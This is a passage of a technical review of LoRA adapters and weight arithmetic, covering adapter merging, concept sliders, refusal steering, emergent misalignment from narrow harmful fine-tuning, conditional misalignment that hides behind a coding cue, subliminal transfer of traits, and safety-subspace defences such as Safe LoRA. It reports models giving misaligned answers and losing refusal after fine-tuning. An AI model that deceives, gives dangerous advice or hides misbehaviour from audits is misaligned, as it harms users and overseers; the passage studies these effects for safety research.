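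Zhang and colleagues merged adapters by averaging their factors and still got useful models. On the text model T5-base, they merged adapters for MNLI and RTE, which both test whether one sentence follows from another. The merged adapter had an average score of 82.5% on the two tests, compared with 81.3% for the better of the original two.

The cross terms probably did little harm because both adapters started from the same random $A$, and $A$ tends to stay close to its starting values, as Zhu and colleagues found with RoBERTa. If the two adapters have exactly the same $A$, averaging the factors gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1 + B_2)A$, which is the same as averaging the products. When Zhang and colleagues started the adapters from different random numbers, the merged results were slightly worse, but not drastically so.

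### Concept Sliders

The clearest example of an adapter used as a graded control comes from image generation. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained adapters that adjust one attribute of a picture, such as a person's age, by an amount the user sets. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion XL, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts the noise in the picture and removes some of it. A text prompt guides the predictions.

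To make an age slider, they train the adapter so that the model's noise prediction for "person" approaches the target

$$\epsilon(\text{person}) + \eta\,[\epsilon(\text{old person}) - \epsilon(\text{young person})]$$

where each $\epsilon$ on this line is a prediction by the frozen base model for the same noisy image, and $\eta$ sets the size of the push. Whatever the predictions for old and young people have in common cancels in the subtraction.

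One pair of prompts often isn't enough. If the model tends to draw old people as men, for example, the difference between its two predictions includes gender as well as age. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add up the differences from many pairs. Both prompts in a pair name the same additional attribute, such as the person's race when one prompt describes an old person and the other a young one, so that attribute cancels.

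For attributes that are hard to put into words, they use pairs of pictures. For eye size, for example, they train the adapter at $\lambda = -1$ on a picture with small eyes and at $\lambda = +1$ on a picture with large eyes. The reversed adapter therefore has its own training examples. A reversed task vector has none, so it may not have a sensible effect. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) applies a similar idea to a newer image model, using the sign of the adapter's weight to switch the lights in a scene on or off.

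The age slider raised the match between the picture and a description of the edit by 3.93 points on a standard measure, compared with 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt, an earlier editing method. It also changed the rest of the picture less: the perceptual distance from the original was 0.06, compared with 0.15 for Prompt-to-Prompt. The eye-size slider increased average eye area to 2.75 times the original.

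Some of this precision comes from timing. Gandikota and colleagues keep the adapter at zero for the first steps of generation, so the base model sets the picture's layout before the slider has any effect. A fairer comparison is with another baseline that also leaves the first steps unchanged, then adds a second prompt. That baseline scored 3.14 for the edit and 0.13 for distance, so the slider still did better.

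They also tested which parts of the training mattered, by counting how often an age edit changed a person's apparent race or gender.

| Training | Strength of edit | Distance from original | Race or gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Without preserved attributes | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

If the last column gives fractions of the 2,500 test images, the full method still changed race or gender in one in ten of them. The low-rank limit helped, but naming the attributes to preserve helped more, so most of the specificity came from the training pairs. This also means that a slider has no protection for unlisted attributes.

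Another slider reduces distorted hands. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 ordinary pictures and in 22% of 150 pictures made with the slider. Gandikota and colleagues interpret this as the slider eliciting an ability the model already had. They also combined up to 50 sliders, but the main evidence that this works is a set of example pictures.

### Subtracting two opposed fine-tunes

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use a similar contrast for text. In their method, contrastive weight steering, they fine-tune one copy of a language model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtract the second weight change from the first.

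For the furniture shop, one copy would learn from French letters that praise sofas and the other from French letters that advise against them. If $s$ is the change that both sets of letters produce, and $b_+$ and $b_-$ are the changes specific to each, then

$$(s + b_+) - (s + b_-) = b_+ - b_-$$

The French, the letter format and the tone are all part of $s$, so they cancel. A single task vector would have included them. The cancellation is exact only if both runs learn the shared part in the same way. Any random difference between the runs stays in the result, as does any accidental difference between the two sets of letters, such as the discouraging ones being shorter.

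The main alternative to weight steering is activation steering, which Ward and colleagues tried with directions from their reasoning adapter. Fierro and Roger report that weight steering often generalised further beyond the training examples than activation steering before it damaged the model's general abilities. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared the two approaches on refusal. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to refuse harmful requests and another to comply with them, then added the difference between the two copies' weights to the original model. The table gives the percentage of requests refused when they targeted requests about crime.

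| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Gemma-3-4B, harmless | Gemma-3-4B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.2 | 42.2 | 0.4 | 34.8 |
| Activation steering | 25.0 | 84.6 | 68.0 | 90.2 |
| Activation steering with a gate | 1.8 | 81.8 | 19.4 | 78.4 |
| Weight steering, MLP output matrices | 15.4 | 86.0 | 3.0 | 83.0 |
| Weight steering, selected MLP channels | 2.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 | 90.8 |

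On both models, weight steering caused fewer mistaken refusals than plain activation steering. One likely reason is that activation steering adds the same vector regardless of the request, whereas the effect of a weight change depends on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes another difference. A weight change in a block alters only what the block computes, but steering after the block shifts the sum of that result and the block's original input, so the two methods can produce different functions.

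Weight steering didn't always outperform activation steering. On Llama, activation steering with a gate (a classifier that decides when to steer) caused far fewer mistaken refusals than weight steering applied to all the MLP output matrices. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed.

The last row of the table shows their own method, which estimates which MLP output channels contribute most to refusal and trains only those, less than 5% of the weights. To test whether the choice of channels mattered, they repeated the training with the lowest-ranked channels. On Llama, the refusal rate for harmful requests was then 20 points lower on average across five categories of harm. On Gemma, the average difference was under four points, and training the lowest-ranked channels still gave a refusal rate of 79.8% on crime. Refusal in Gemma therefore largely fails the uniqueness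 test, much as truthfulness did in Alpaca-7B.

The edit also affects topics other than crime. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, the Llama model edited for crime refused 100% of the requests in a group about legal matters, up from 65%.

### A two-layer example

Even in a model with just two layers, the output need not change in proportion to $\lambda$. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by a single weight. Both weights are 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1 × 1 = 1. An adapter that adds 0.5 to each weight raises the output to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. At strength $\lambda$, the output is

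$$(1 + 0.5\lambda)^2 = 1 + \lambda + 0.25\lambda^2$$

A linear control would add 1.25 for every unit of $\lambda$.

| λ | Actual output | Output of a linear control |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | −4 |
| −2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 |

In this example, doubling the adapter raises the output by more than twice the original increase, and subtracting the adapter from the base weights lowers the output by less than adding it raised it. Subtracting four times the adapter gives exactly the base model's output. There are no non-linear functions between the layers, so the output changes non-linearly only because two changed weights are multiplied together.

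The output changes nearly linearly with the adapter's scale if the adapter is weak. If it adds 0.05 to each weight, the output rises from 1 to 1.1025. Doubling the adapter raises the output to 1.21, close to the 1.205 that linear scaling would give. This may partly explain why task arithmetic works as well as it does.

Two adapters interact in the same way if they change different layers. Suppose one adds 0.5 to the first weight and the other adds 0.5 to the second. Each alone raises the output by 0.5, but together they raise it by 1.25. If both change the first weight instead, their effects add up exactly, since (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) × 1 = 2.

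*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that adding task vectors depends critically on the assumption that they occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors are usually close to perpendicular. But the effects of perpendicular updates are not necessarily independent, even though the updates don't overwrite each other's weights. In the example, the changes (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are exactly perpendicular and still interact. The survey also notes that interactions between components can produce behaviour that a linear model wouldn't predict.

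Measurements on real models show a mixture of linear and non-linear effects. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that a model with two task vectors has internal features that are approximately the sum of those in two models with one task vector each. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced fine-tuned CLIP models with linear approximations and found that adding task vectors then gave noticeably lower accuracy, so the non-linear part had been contributing to accuracy. But subtracting task vectors worked better in the linear versions.

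### Interference between added adapters

When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors for CLIP, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate models. A model combining all eight task vectors kept 91.2%. Later measurements on language models are mostly less favourable.

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added the matrix products of four public adapters (mathematics, code, general language and medicine) to their base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

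| Adapters added | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Four at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Four at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |

Halving the adapters' strength restored the GSM8K score. None of the four adapters improved GSM8K when used alone, so the best score one could expect was roughly the base model's, which setting the strength to zero would also have achieved. The restored score therefore doesn't show that the model had gained four skills without conflict.

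Interaction doesn't account for all of the losses at full strength either, because some of the adapters lowered scores by themselves. The interaction is the combined effect minus the separate effects, which in the two-layer example is 1.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.25.

The adapters' names were a poor guide to their effects. Aharon and colleagues searched for the best strength for each adapter on a small sample of GSM8K math problems, and the best value for the mathematics adapter was −0.5, which means subtracting it at half strength. On the full tests, the resulting combination did better than adding all four adapters at full strength, but no better than adding all four at half strength.

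Some reported interference also comes from faulty files. Aharon and colleagues found one public adapter that was too weak to have any effect and another that was labeled for Llama-3.1 but trained on Llama-3. Including these two raised the number of points lost on GSM8K from 9.2 to 21.7, almost entirely because of the mislabeled one. Of 80 public adapters they picked at random, only 7.5% passed their checks.

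Other studies report widely different losses from merging. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) reports an average loss of 20.24 points when merging ordinary LoRA adapters, and 5.42 for adapters trained with its own method, which limits changes along the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. *Exploring Sparse Adapters for Scalable Merging of Parameter Efficient Experts* (2025) studies adapters that each change only a selected set of weights. Merging these adapters reduced performance mainly because other adapters changed the weights a task had selected, which accounted for a loss of 20.61% of single-task performance.

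*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) stored documents in separate adapters and merged exactly the adapters needed for each set of questions. Accuracy was highest with one adapter and fell steadily as the number rose to five. *Mostly Reading* (2026) merged 200 pairs of document adapters and found average changes in accuracy between −0.016 and +0.001, depending on how similar the documents were. The two results are compatible if interference grows with the number of adapters merged, since two adapters form only one pair that can interfere, while five form ten.

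*Mostly Reading* found no correlation between the loss and the distance between two adapters' weights. Engineers therefore can't rely on comparing weights to find compatible adapters, and have to test the combination.

Combining adapters can also change behaviour that the test scores don't measure. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merging can bring back traces of step-by-step reasoning, and attributes this to conflicts between the adapters in the model's last layers. Such behaviour is harder to locate because it depends on the combination and may not belong to any single adapter.

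### Choosing adapters for each input

A system can select a few adapters for each input, which is called routing, instead of adding them all permanently. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) argues that routing limits interference because adapters unrelated to the input receive weights close to zero. Some systems train the router. *Localized LoRA-MoE* (Barazandeh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) divides each weight matrix into blocks with their own small adapters and a learned router, and reports better results than with fixed combinations.

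*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) routes inputs to adapters without training a router. For each adapter and each matrix it modifies, the method stores the average direction in which the adapter pushes the output on examples from its own training data. For a new input, it computes each adapter's direction, selects the adapters whose directions are closest to their own stored averages, and mixes their outputs, giving more weight to closer matches.

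They tested this with 48 adapters for Llama 2, each trained on one language task. The averages below combine several kinds of score.

| Choice of adapter | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own adapter | 58.2 | 62.7 |
| LoRAWeaver, all 48 available | 50.2 | 56.9 |
| LoRAWeaver, the task's own adapter withheld | 47.7 | 54.5 |

Routing fell well short of always using the right adapter, and the two-layer example suggests one possible reason. As D Souza and colleagues point out, mixing outputs is exactly the same as mixing updates within a single matrix. But LoRAWeaver chooses separately for each matrix, so a model may use one task's adapter in an early layer and another's in a later layer, a combination that no training run has produced.

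Withholding the task's own adapter lowered the average by only about 2.5 points. In some groups of tasks, other adapters did better than the task's own. For example, on questions about what a pronoun refers to, the smaller model scored 53.0 with the task's own adapter and 64.0 with adapters for other tasks. Part of that score presumably comes from the base model, which can do some of these tasks without any adapter.

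Deleting one adapter's file from such a system may not remove much of the skill it was trained for. The other 47 adapters would still work as before, and the router would send the same requests to the next closest ones, which recover most of the score on these tasks.

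## An adapter trained on bad financial advice that changes answers on other subjects

In the routing experiment, adapters trained for other tasks sometimes did better than the task's own adapter. An adapter can also do harm outside the task it was trained for. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on bad behaviour in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

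This can happen because two read vectors may agree on every training input but differ on new ones, as in the earlier example with multiples of (1, 1). Suppose the three entries of an activation record whether the user wants advice, whether the subject is money and whether it is medicine. A financial question is then (1, 1, 0) and a medical one (1, 0, 1). The read vector (0, 1, 0) responds only to the financial question, while (1, 0, 0) responds equally to both. If every training example is financial, the data doesn't favour (0, 1, 0) over (1, 0, 0). Real activations are less tidy. However, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, cite evidence that harmful fine-tuning produces general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the training subject.

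### Risky advice, sound advice, risky advice again

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a sound one. They trained each model in three phases that alternated between risky and sound answers, starting with either type. They compared a single rank-1 adapter ($\alpha = 256$) with rank-32 adapters ($\alpha = 64$) on all the target matrices.

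During training, the researchers asked the model eight harmless questions and sampled 50 answers to each. GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

Training on risky financial advice produced a large rise in misaligned answers to these innocent questions, so the adapter fails the specificity test. But Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, which the model treated much as before.

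About 40 examples of sound advice sharply reduced the misalignment rate, and the model stayed aligned through a second round of risky training. This apparent resistance to further bad training came largely from a difference in length, since the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, they could misalign the realigned model again.

It is unclear how length had this effect. Supervised training penalises errors on every token, so the longer answers may simply have given the sound-advice phase more influence over the weights. Rao and colleagues conclude that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, though they don't deny that it exists. The scoring threshold is another reason for caution about sudden changes, because the reported rate can jump when typical alignment scores fall gradually from 35 to 25.

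They also looked for a sign of misalignment in the adapter's weights. For a vector $v_t$ from the adapter at training step $t$, they calculated

$$\cos(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t)$$

This is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line during training and +1 if it has just reversed direction. Earlier work had reported a sharp turn when misalignment began. Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

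### Whether a lower rank keeps the change narrow

The two kinds of adapter gave similar results, except that the misalignment rate was more erratic with the rank-32 adapters when training began with sound advice. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank. The scale $\alpha/r$ was 256 for the small adapter and, under the standard formula, 2 for the large ones. The small adapter was also trained at twice the learning rate and applied to fewer matrices.

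*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a more direct test, using insecure code as the training data. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the smallest adapter had the least specific effect. Broad misalignment fell nearly to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 8, 32 and then 64. Higher-rank models answered in code more often, which could have hidden misalignment, but misalignment also fell among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

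This pattern did not hold for the 14-billion-parameter model, the size Rao and colleagues used, so *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* treats it as a property of the larger model rather than of low-rank training in general. An engineer can't assume a low rank will confine a behaviour to the subject of the training data.

### Which questions reveal the spread

How specific an adapter's effects appear also depends on the test questions. Askin and colleagues built twelve training sets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising a text and summarising one). They trained a rank-32 adapter on harmful answers from one set at a time, then tested it on all twelve kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the three training subjects and all twelve kinds.

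| Harmful training task | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 59.6 | 52.3 |
| Tutoring | 69.4 | 62.7 |
| Critique | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Summarisation | 22.7 | 24.2 |

Misalignment usually spread most strongly to questions with the same task as the training data, and changing the subject made less difference. An auditor who tests a bad-financial-advice adapter on medical advice is therefore likely to find a large effect, while one who asks for summaries may find much less and wrongly conclude that the adapter affects only financial advice. Summaries may also leave less room for a harmful but coherent answer.

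An artificial version of the experiment supports this. Askin and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on invented tasks and domains, then fine-tuned it to give the unwanted answer to one task in one domain. The rate of unwanted answers to that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one almost unrelated to the training domain. The rate barely changed on one of the other tasks. This model had no adapter, so the pattern isn't specific to LoRA.

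### A second adapter trained on good data

Askin and colleagues tried to repair their misaligned models by merging each harmful adapter into the base model, then training a new adapter on good answers from one of the twelve sets. They sampled 960 answers to questions on 29 subjects. For most combinations of harmful and good data, misalignment fell to near zero, even when the two differed in subject and task, so good summaries of financial documents can in principle repair a model trained on bad medical advice.

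The repair restored the measured behaviour but did not delete the harmful update. If $\Delta_1$ is the harmful update and $\Delta_2$ the repairing one, the final weights are

$$W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$$

Detaching the second adapter leaves $W_0 + \Delta_1$, the misaligned model, so in that sense the second adapter only offset the first change. It would have cancelled that change completely if $\Delta_2 = -\Delta_1$. This is possible because both adapters have rank 32 and cover the same matrices, but training rewards good answers and does not directly reward cancellation.

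A second adapter can restore good answers without cancelling the first adapter's change to the weights. In the earlier two-layer model, each layer multiplies by 1. If a harmful adapter raises the first weight to 1.5 and a repairing adapter lowers the second to 2/3, the output matches the base model's again, but both weights differ from their original values. If the model had another path that used the first layer's result, that path would still receive 1.5 times its original value.

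Comparing $\Delta_2$ with $-\Delta_1$ in each matrix measures how much of the first update the second cancels. Askin and colleagues used the same random seed for both steps. If this gave both adapters the same initial $A$, they would probably respond to similar input directions, which would make close cancellation easier than for two unrelated adapters.

Behavioural tests can also show that a repair was incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. On the usual eight questions, misalignment was close to zero. When they also told the model to format its answer as a Python string, a cue resembling the insecure-code training, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%. That is roughly ten answers if the figure averages 800 answers from each of three training runs.

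The effect was much larger when they mixed both kinds of data in one training set. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding cue and less than 0.4% without it. Harmless examples train the model to distinguish the contexts, much as adding sound medical answers would favour the read vector that responds only to money. The harmful behaviour becomes more specific to one context, so a general test is more likely to miss it.

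Askin and colleagues used a test that covers the training subjects and all four tasks, so it contains some of the relevant cues. But misalignment confined to one subject would have little effect on an average over 29 subjects. A low average is therefore good evidence that the broad misalignment is gone, but weaker evidence that no misalignment remains.

### Effects carried by heads of the base model

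Training that changes weights in one part of a model can alter the computation in another. In the two-layer example, suppose an adapter raises only the first weight to 1.5. The second layer's weight is frozen, but its output still rises from 1 to 1.5. Replacing that output with the base model's value, 1, removes the effect, even though the adapter is still attached and the weight it changed is in the first layer.

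An exploratory experiment from August 2026 applied this kind of replacement to a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct adapter trained on bad medical advice. The experimenter ran the adapted and base models on the same questions and copied the outputs of selected components from the base model into the adapted one. Out of 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks, a search selected 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. On 36 medical questions, the base model gave 30 safe answers and the adapted model gave three. Copying the outputs of the 17 heads raised the adapted model's total to 27.

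Copying 17 random components had much less effect on a multiple-choice version of the test, so the choice of heads mattered. As with the intruder dimensions in Llama 2, size was a poor predictor of importance. The rank correlation between how strongly the adapter had changed a component and how much copying that component helped was slightly negative (−0.167).

This evidence is preliminary because the experiment used one random seed and tested each of two models on only 30 to 36 questions. After the experimenter adjusted the search for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying 14 components raised the number of safe answers from three to 19 out of 30. All of these questions were medical, so the results concern the trained behaviour and don't show that the same heads cause it to spread to other subjects. In Qwen, copying the heads also changed scores on unrelated science questions, but not accuracy.

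The write-up is also unclear about which weights were trained. It describes a rank-1 adapter on the MLP output matrices, but the search it reports began by ranking heads and MLP slices by how much the adapter had changed them. An adapter confined to the MLPs would have left every head's weights unchanged. Until this is resolved, the experiment is better evidence that weight changes are a poor guide to which components produce the effect than that training changed the MLPs while the effect arose in the heads.

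A single direction explained less of the behaviour. The experimenter averaged the difference between the two models' activations and removed that direction from the adapted model, which raised its safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. Adding the direction to the base model reduced its safe answers from 14 to 9, but a random direction of the same size also reduced them, to 12.

Askin and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry in their artificial model. Adding a direction lowered the rate of aligned answers from 96% to 23%, but subtracting it from the misaligned model raised the rate only from 55% to 64%. Adding and removing a direction are therefore separate tests, and this problem also affects the search for directions that carry safety in general.

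### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow training can also change a model's activations on text unrelated to the training subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

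$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } (h^{\text{tuned}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j)$$

They then translated these differences into words. For a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they magnified the difference, added it to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

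The team tested 33 fine-tuned models, including six trained on harmful medical, sporting or financial advice. When GPT-5 had the activation results and could question each model five times, it identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. With 50 questions but no activation results, it did so in 39%. An adapter can therefore fail the specificity test inside the model even when nothing unusual appears in ordinary conversation.

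Minder and colleagues also checked whether these differences affected the models' predictions, using models trained on false facts. Let $P$ be the projection onto the direction $\bar\delta$. They replaced the tuned activation with

$$P h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)h^{\text{tuned}}$$

which restores the original model's value along that one direction. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse, and in two of the three models, predictions on unrelated text improved. They interpret the direction as overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its error by always leaning towards that subject, whatever the input.

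A constant push of this kind might also help explain why good data from one field repairs behaviour in others, since an opposing constant push would also affect answers on every subject, but nobody has shown that the repair works this way. The traces mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data, though the models sometimes learned the intended facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so these results apply mainly to narrow fine-tuning.

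### Copies outside the adapter file

A harmful trait can also pass to another model, where it would remain even if the original adapter were deleted. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's apparently harmless output. Askin and colleagues used their misaligned Llama models as teachers, filtered out answers with low alignment or coherence scores, and trained fresh copies of the original model on the rest. The teachers gave misaligned answers 52.1% of the time, and the students did so 29.8% of the time.

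During training, part of a trait's trace can also be outside the weights. Optimisers such as AdamW keep a running average of recent gradients, called the first moment, and use it in later updates. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) trained small models on number sequences from a teacher model that had a preference for owls. Copying only the first moment into a matched training run left that model's outputs unchanged at first, but its weights diverged as training continued on other data. Reproducing the full later effect required copying the weights as well.

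Xu's main experiments tested harmless traits in models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, so they don't show how much this matters for misalignment. A finished adapter file normally leaves out the optimiser's averages, but someone who resets an adapter's weights and resumes training with the old averages may restore part of the deleted change.

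## The search for a separate safety subspace in Llama and Qwen models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can weaken this training, even when the new data is harmless. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, trained an adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 ordinary instructions. The model then failed to refuse 87% of harmful requests, up from 3%.

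A company that fine-tunes models for customers would like to prevent this without inspecting every training example. If safety training changed the weights in only a few identifiable directions, the company could let customers train freely and then adjust each update to leave those directions unchanged. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that a small share of a model's weights matters far more to its safety than the rest.

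### Safe LoRA

Llama 2 is available both as a pretrained model and as a chat model with safety training. For each matrix that an adapter changes, Hsu and colleagues subtract the pretrained weights from the chat weights:

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}$$

They call the space spanned by the columns of $V$ the alignment subspace. To keep only the part of the adapter's update inside it, they multiply $\Delta W$ by

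$$\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

They do this only in layers where the projection would change the direction of the update a lot, as measured by cosine similarity.

For a square matrix $V$, this formula as written either makes $\hat{C}$ the identity, which has no effect, or is undefined because $V$ isn't invertible. The query and value matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama 2 are square, so the good results they report for this version presumably depend on how their software handled a nearly singular matrix.

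They also propose a faster version, which did slightly better in their comparisons:

$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

This multiplies the part of the update along each write direction of $V$ by $\sigma_i^2/\lVert V \rVert_F$, where $\sigma_i$ is the singular value for that direction. If $V$ has singular values 0.4 and 0.3, its norm is 0.5 and the multipliers are 0.32 and 0.18. The method therefore keeps more of the update along directions that chat training changed strongly, but in this example it also shrinks the whole update to less than a third of its size.

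The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 scored harm from 1 to 5. Usefulness is a score out of 10 for general conversation and the percentage overlap with a reference summary for the summaries.

| Training data | Method | Usefulness | Harm | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 4.54 | 4.66 | 95.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 6.34 | 1.06 | 3.0% |
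| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 50.7% | 2.63 | 45.5% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 1.30 | 8.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary instructions | LoRA | 5.06 | 2.25 | 86.7% |
| 50,000 ordinary instructions | Safe LoRA | 5.62 | 1.09 | 6.7% |

The first pair of rows is weak evidence for a safety subspace. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 6.31 for conversation and 1.06 for harm, so deleting the adapter would have worked just as well. The summaries are a better test because the adapter improved them. The original model scored 34%, and Safe LoRA kept nearly all of the gain while projecting only about 11% of the adapted layers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had to project about 35%, and mixing some safe examples into the training data worked about as well as Safe LoRA.

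Even the result on summaries doesn't show that the chosen directions matter, because shrinking the update in those layers might have had the same effect. A repair that works after one kind of training also may not work after another. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports that a related repair, which removes an update's two strongest singular directions, restored refusal in four models after short fine-tuning. But on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training made the repair less effective.

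There is also a conceptual problem, because a subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite. Suppose safety training moves two weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and a later update of (−1, 0.5) reverses this while adding something new. The part of the update inside the alignment subspace is (−1, 0), which is the reversal. Safe LoRA's approach would keep that part and discard the rest.

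Defenders of projection disagree about which part to keep. Like Safe LoRA, *AsFT* (2025) treats the difference between aligned and unaligned weights as a safe direction for training. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) lists other methods that do roughly the opposite. Some remove the part of the training gradient that conflicts with safety, and others confine the adapter to directions that leave certain activations unaffected.

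### Keeping or removing the alignment directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the premise behind these defences on three Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models. They used full fine-tuning, not low-rank adapters, so their results apply to adapters only indirectly.

They start from the same difference $V$ between aligned and pretrained weights. They apply SVD to it and take the $k$ strongest write directions, $U_k$, as the candidate safety subspace. They then split a later update $\Delta$ in two:

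$$\Delta_{\text{parallel}} = U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta, \qquad \Delta_{\text{orthogonal}} = (I - U_kU_k^{\top})\Delta$$

Parallel projection keeps only the part of the update that lies in the subspace, and orthogonal projection removes that part. In the example with two weights, the parallel part is (−1, 0) and the orthogonal part is (0, 0.5).

A released chat model has learned much more than safety, so $V$ also includes changes for following instructions and holding a conversation. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with models they had trained only on safe answers. As controls, they used randomly chosen singular directions of $V$ and the singular directions of a random matrix.

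The team trained each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. They then measured the share of each update's energy, the sum of its squared entries, that fell inside the subspace. For both kinds of training, this share rose in proportion to the number of directions in the subspace, and random subspaces captured about as much. By this measure, the harmful update did not use the subspace more than the mathematics update did, which is evidence against the subspace being specific to safety.

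But equal energy did not mean equal effects on behaviour. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update that lay in the top quarter of the directions, or in a random quarter. Mathematics is the percentage of GSM8K problems solved after mathematics training, and harm is a score from 1 to 5 after harmful training.

| Model | Maths before | Top quarter | Random quarter | Whole update | Harm before | Top quarter | Random quarter | Whole update |
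|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 21 | 17 | 36 | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.05 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 | 53 | 50 | 61 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.65 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 | 64 | 63 | 72 | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 81 | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 2.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 24 | 23 | 30 | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify whatever the model is learning, whether useful or harmful. The results for the two smallest models fit this well. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the top quarter of directions produced 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the increase in harm, about twice as much of each as the random quarter.

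The effects were less even in the three larger models. The top quarter produced about a third of the increase in harm, compared with 4–12% for the random quarter, but their mathematics scores differed by no more than one point. With 1,319 test problems, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The top directions may therefore be somewhat selective for harm in these models, although the harm and mathematics scales aren't directly comparable.

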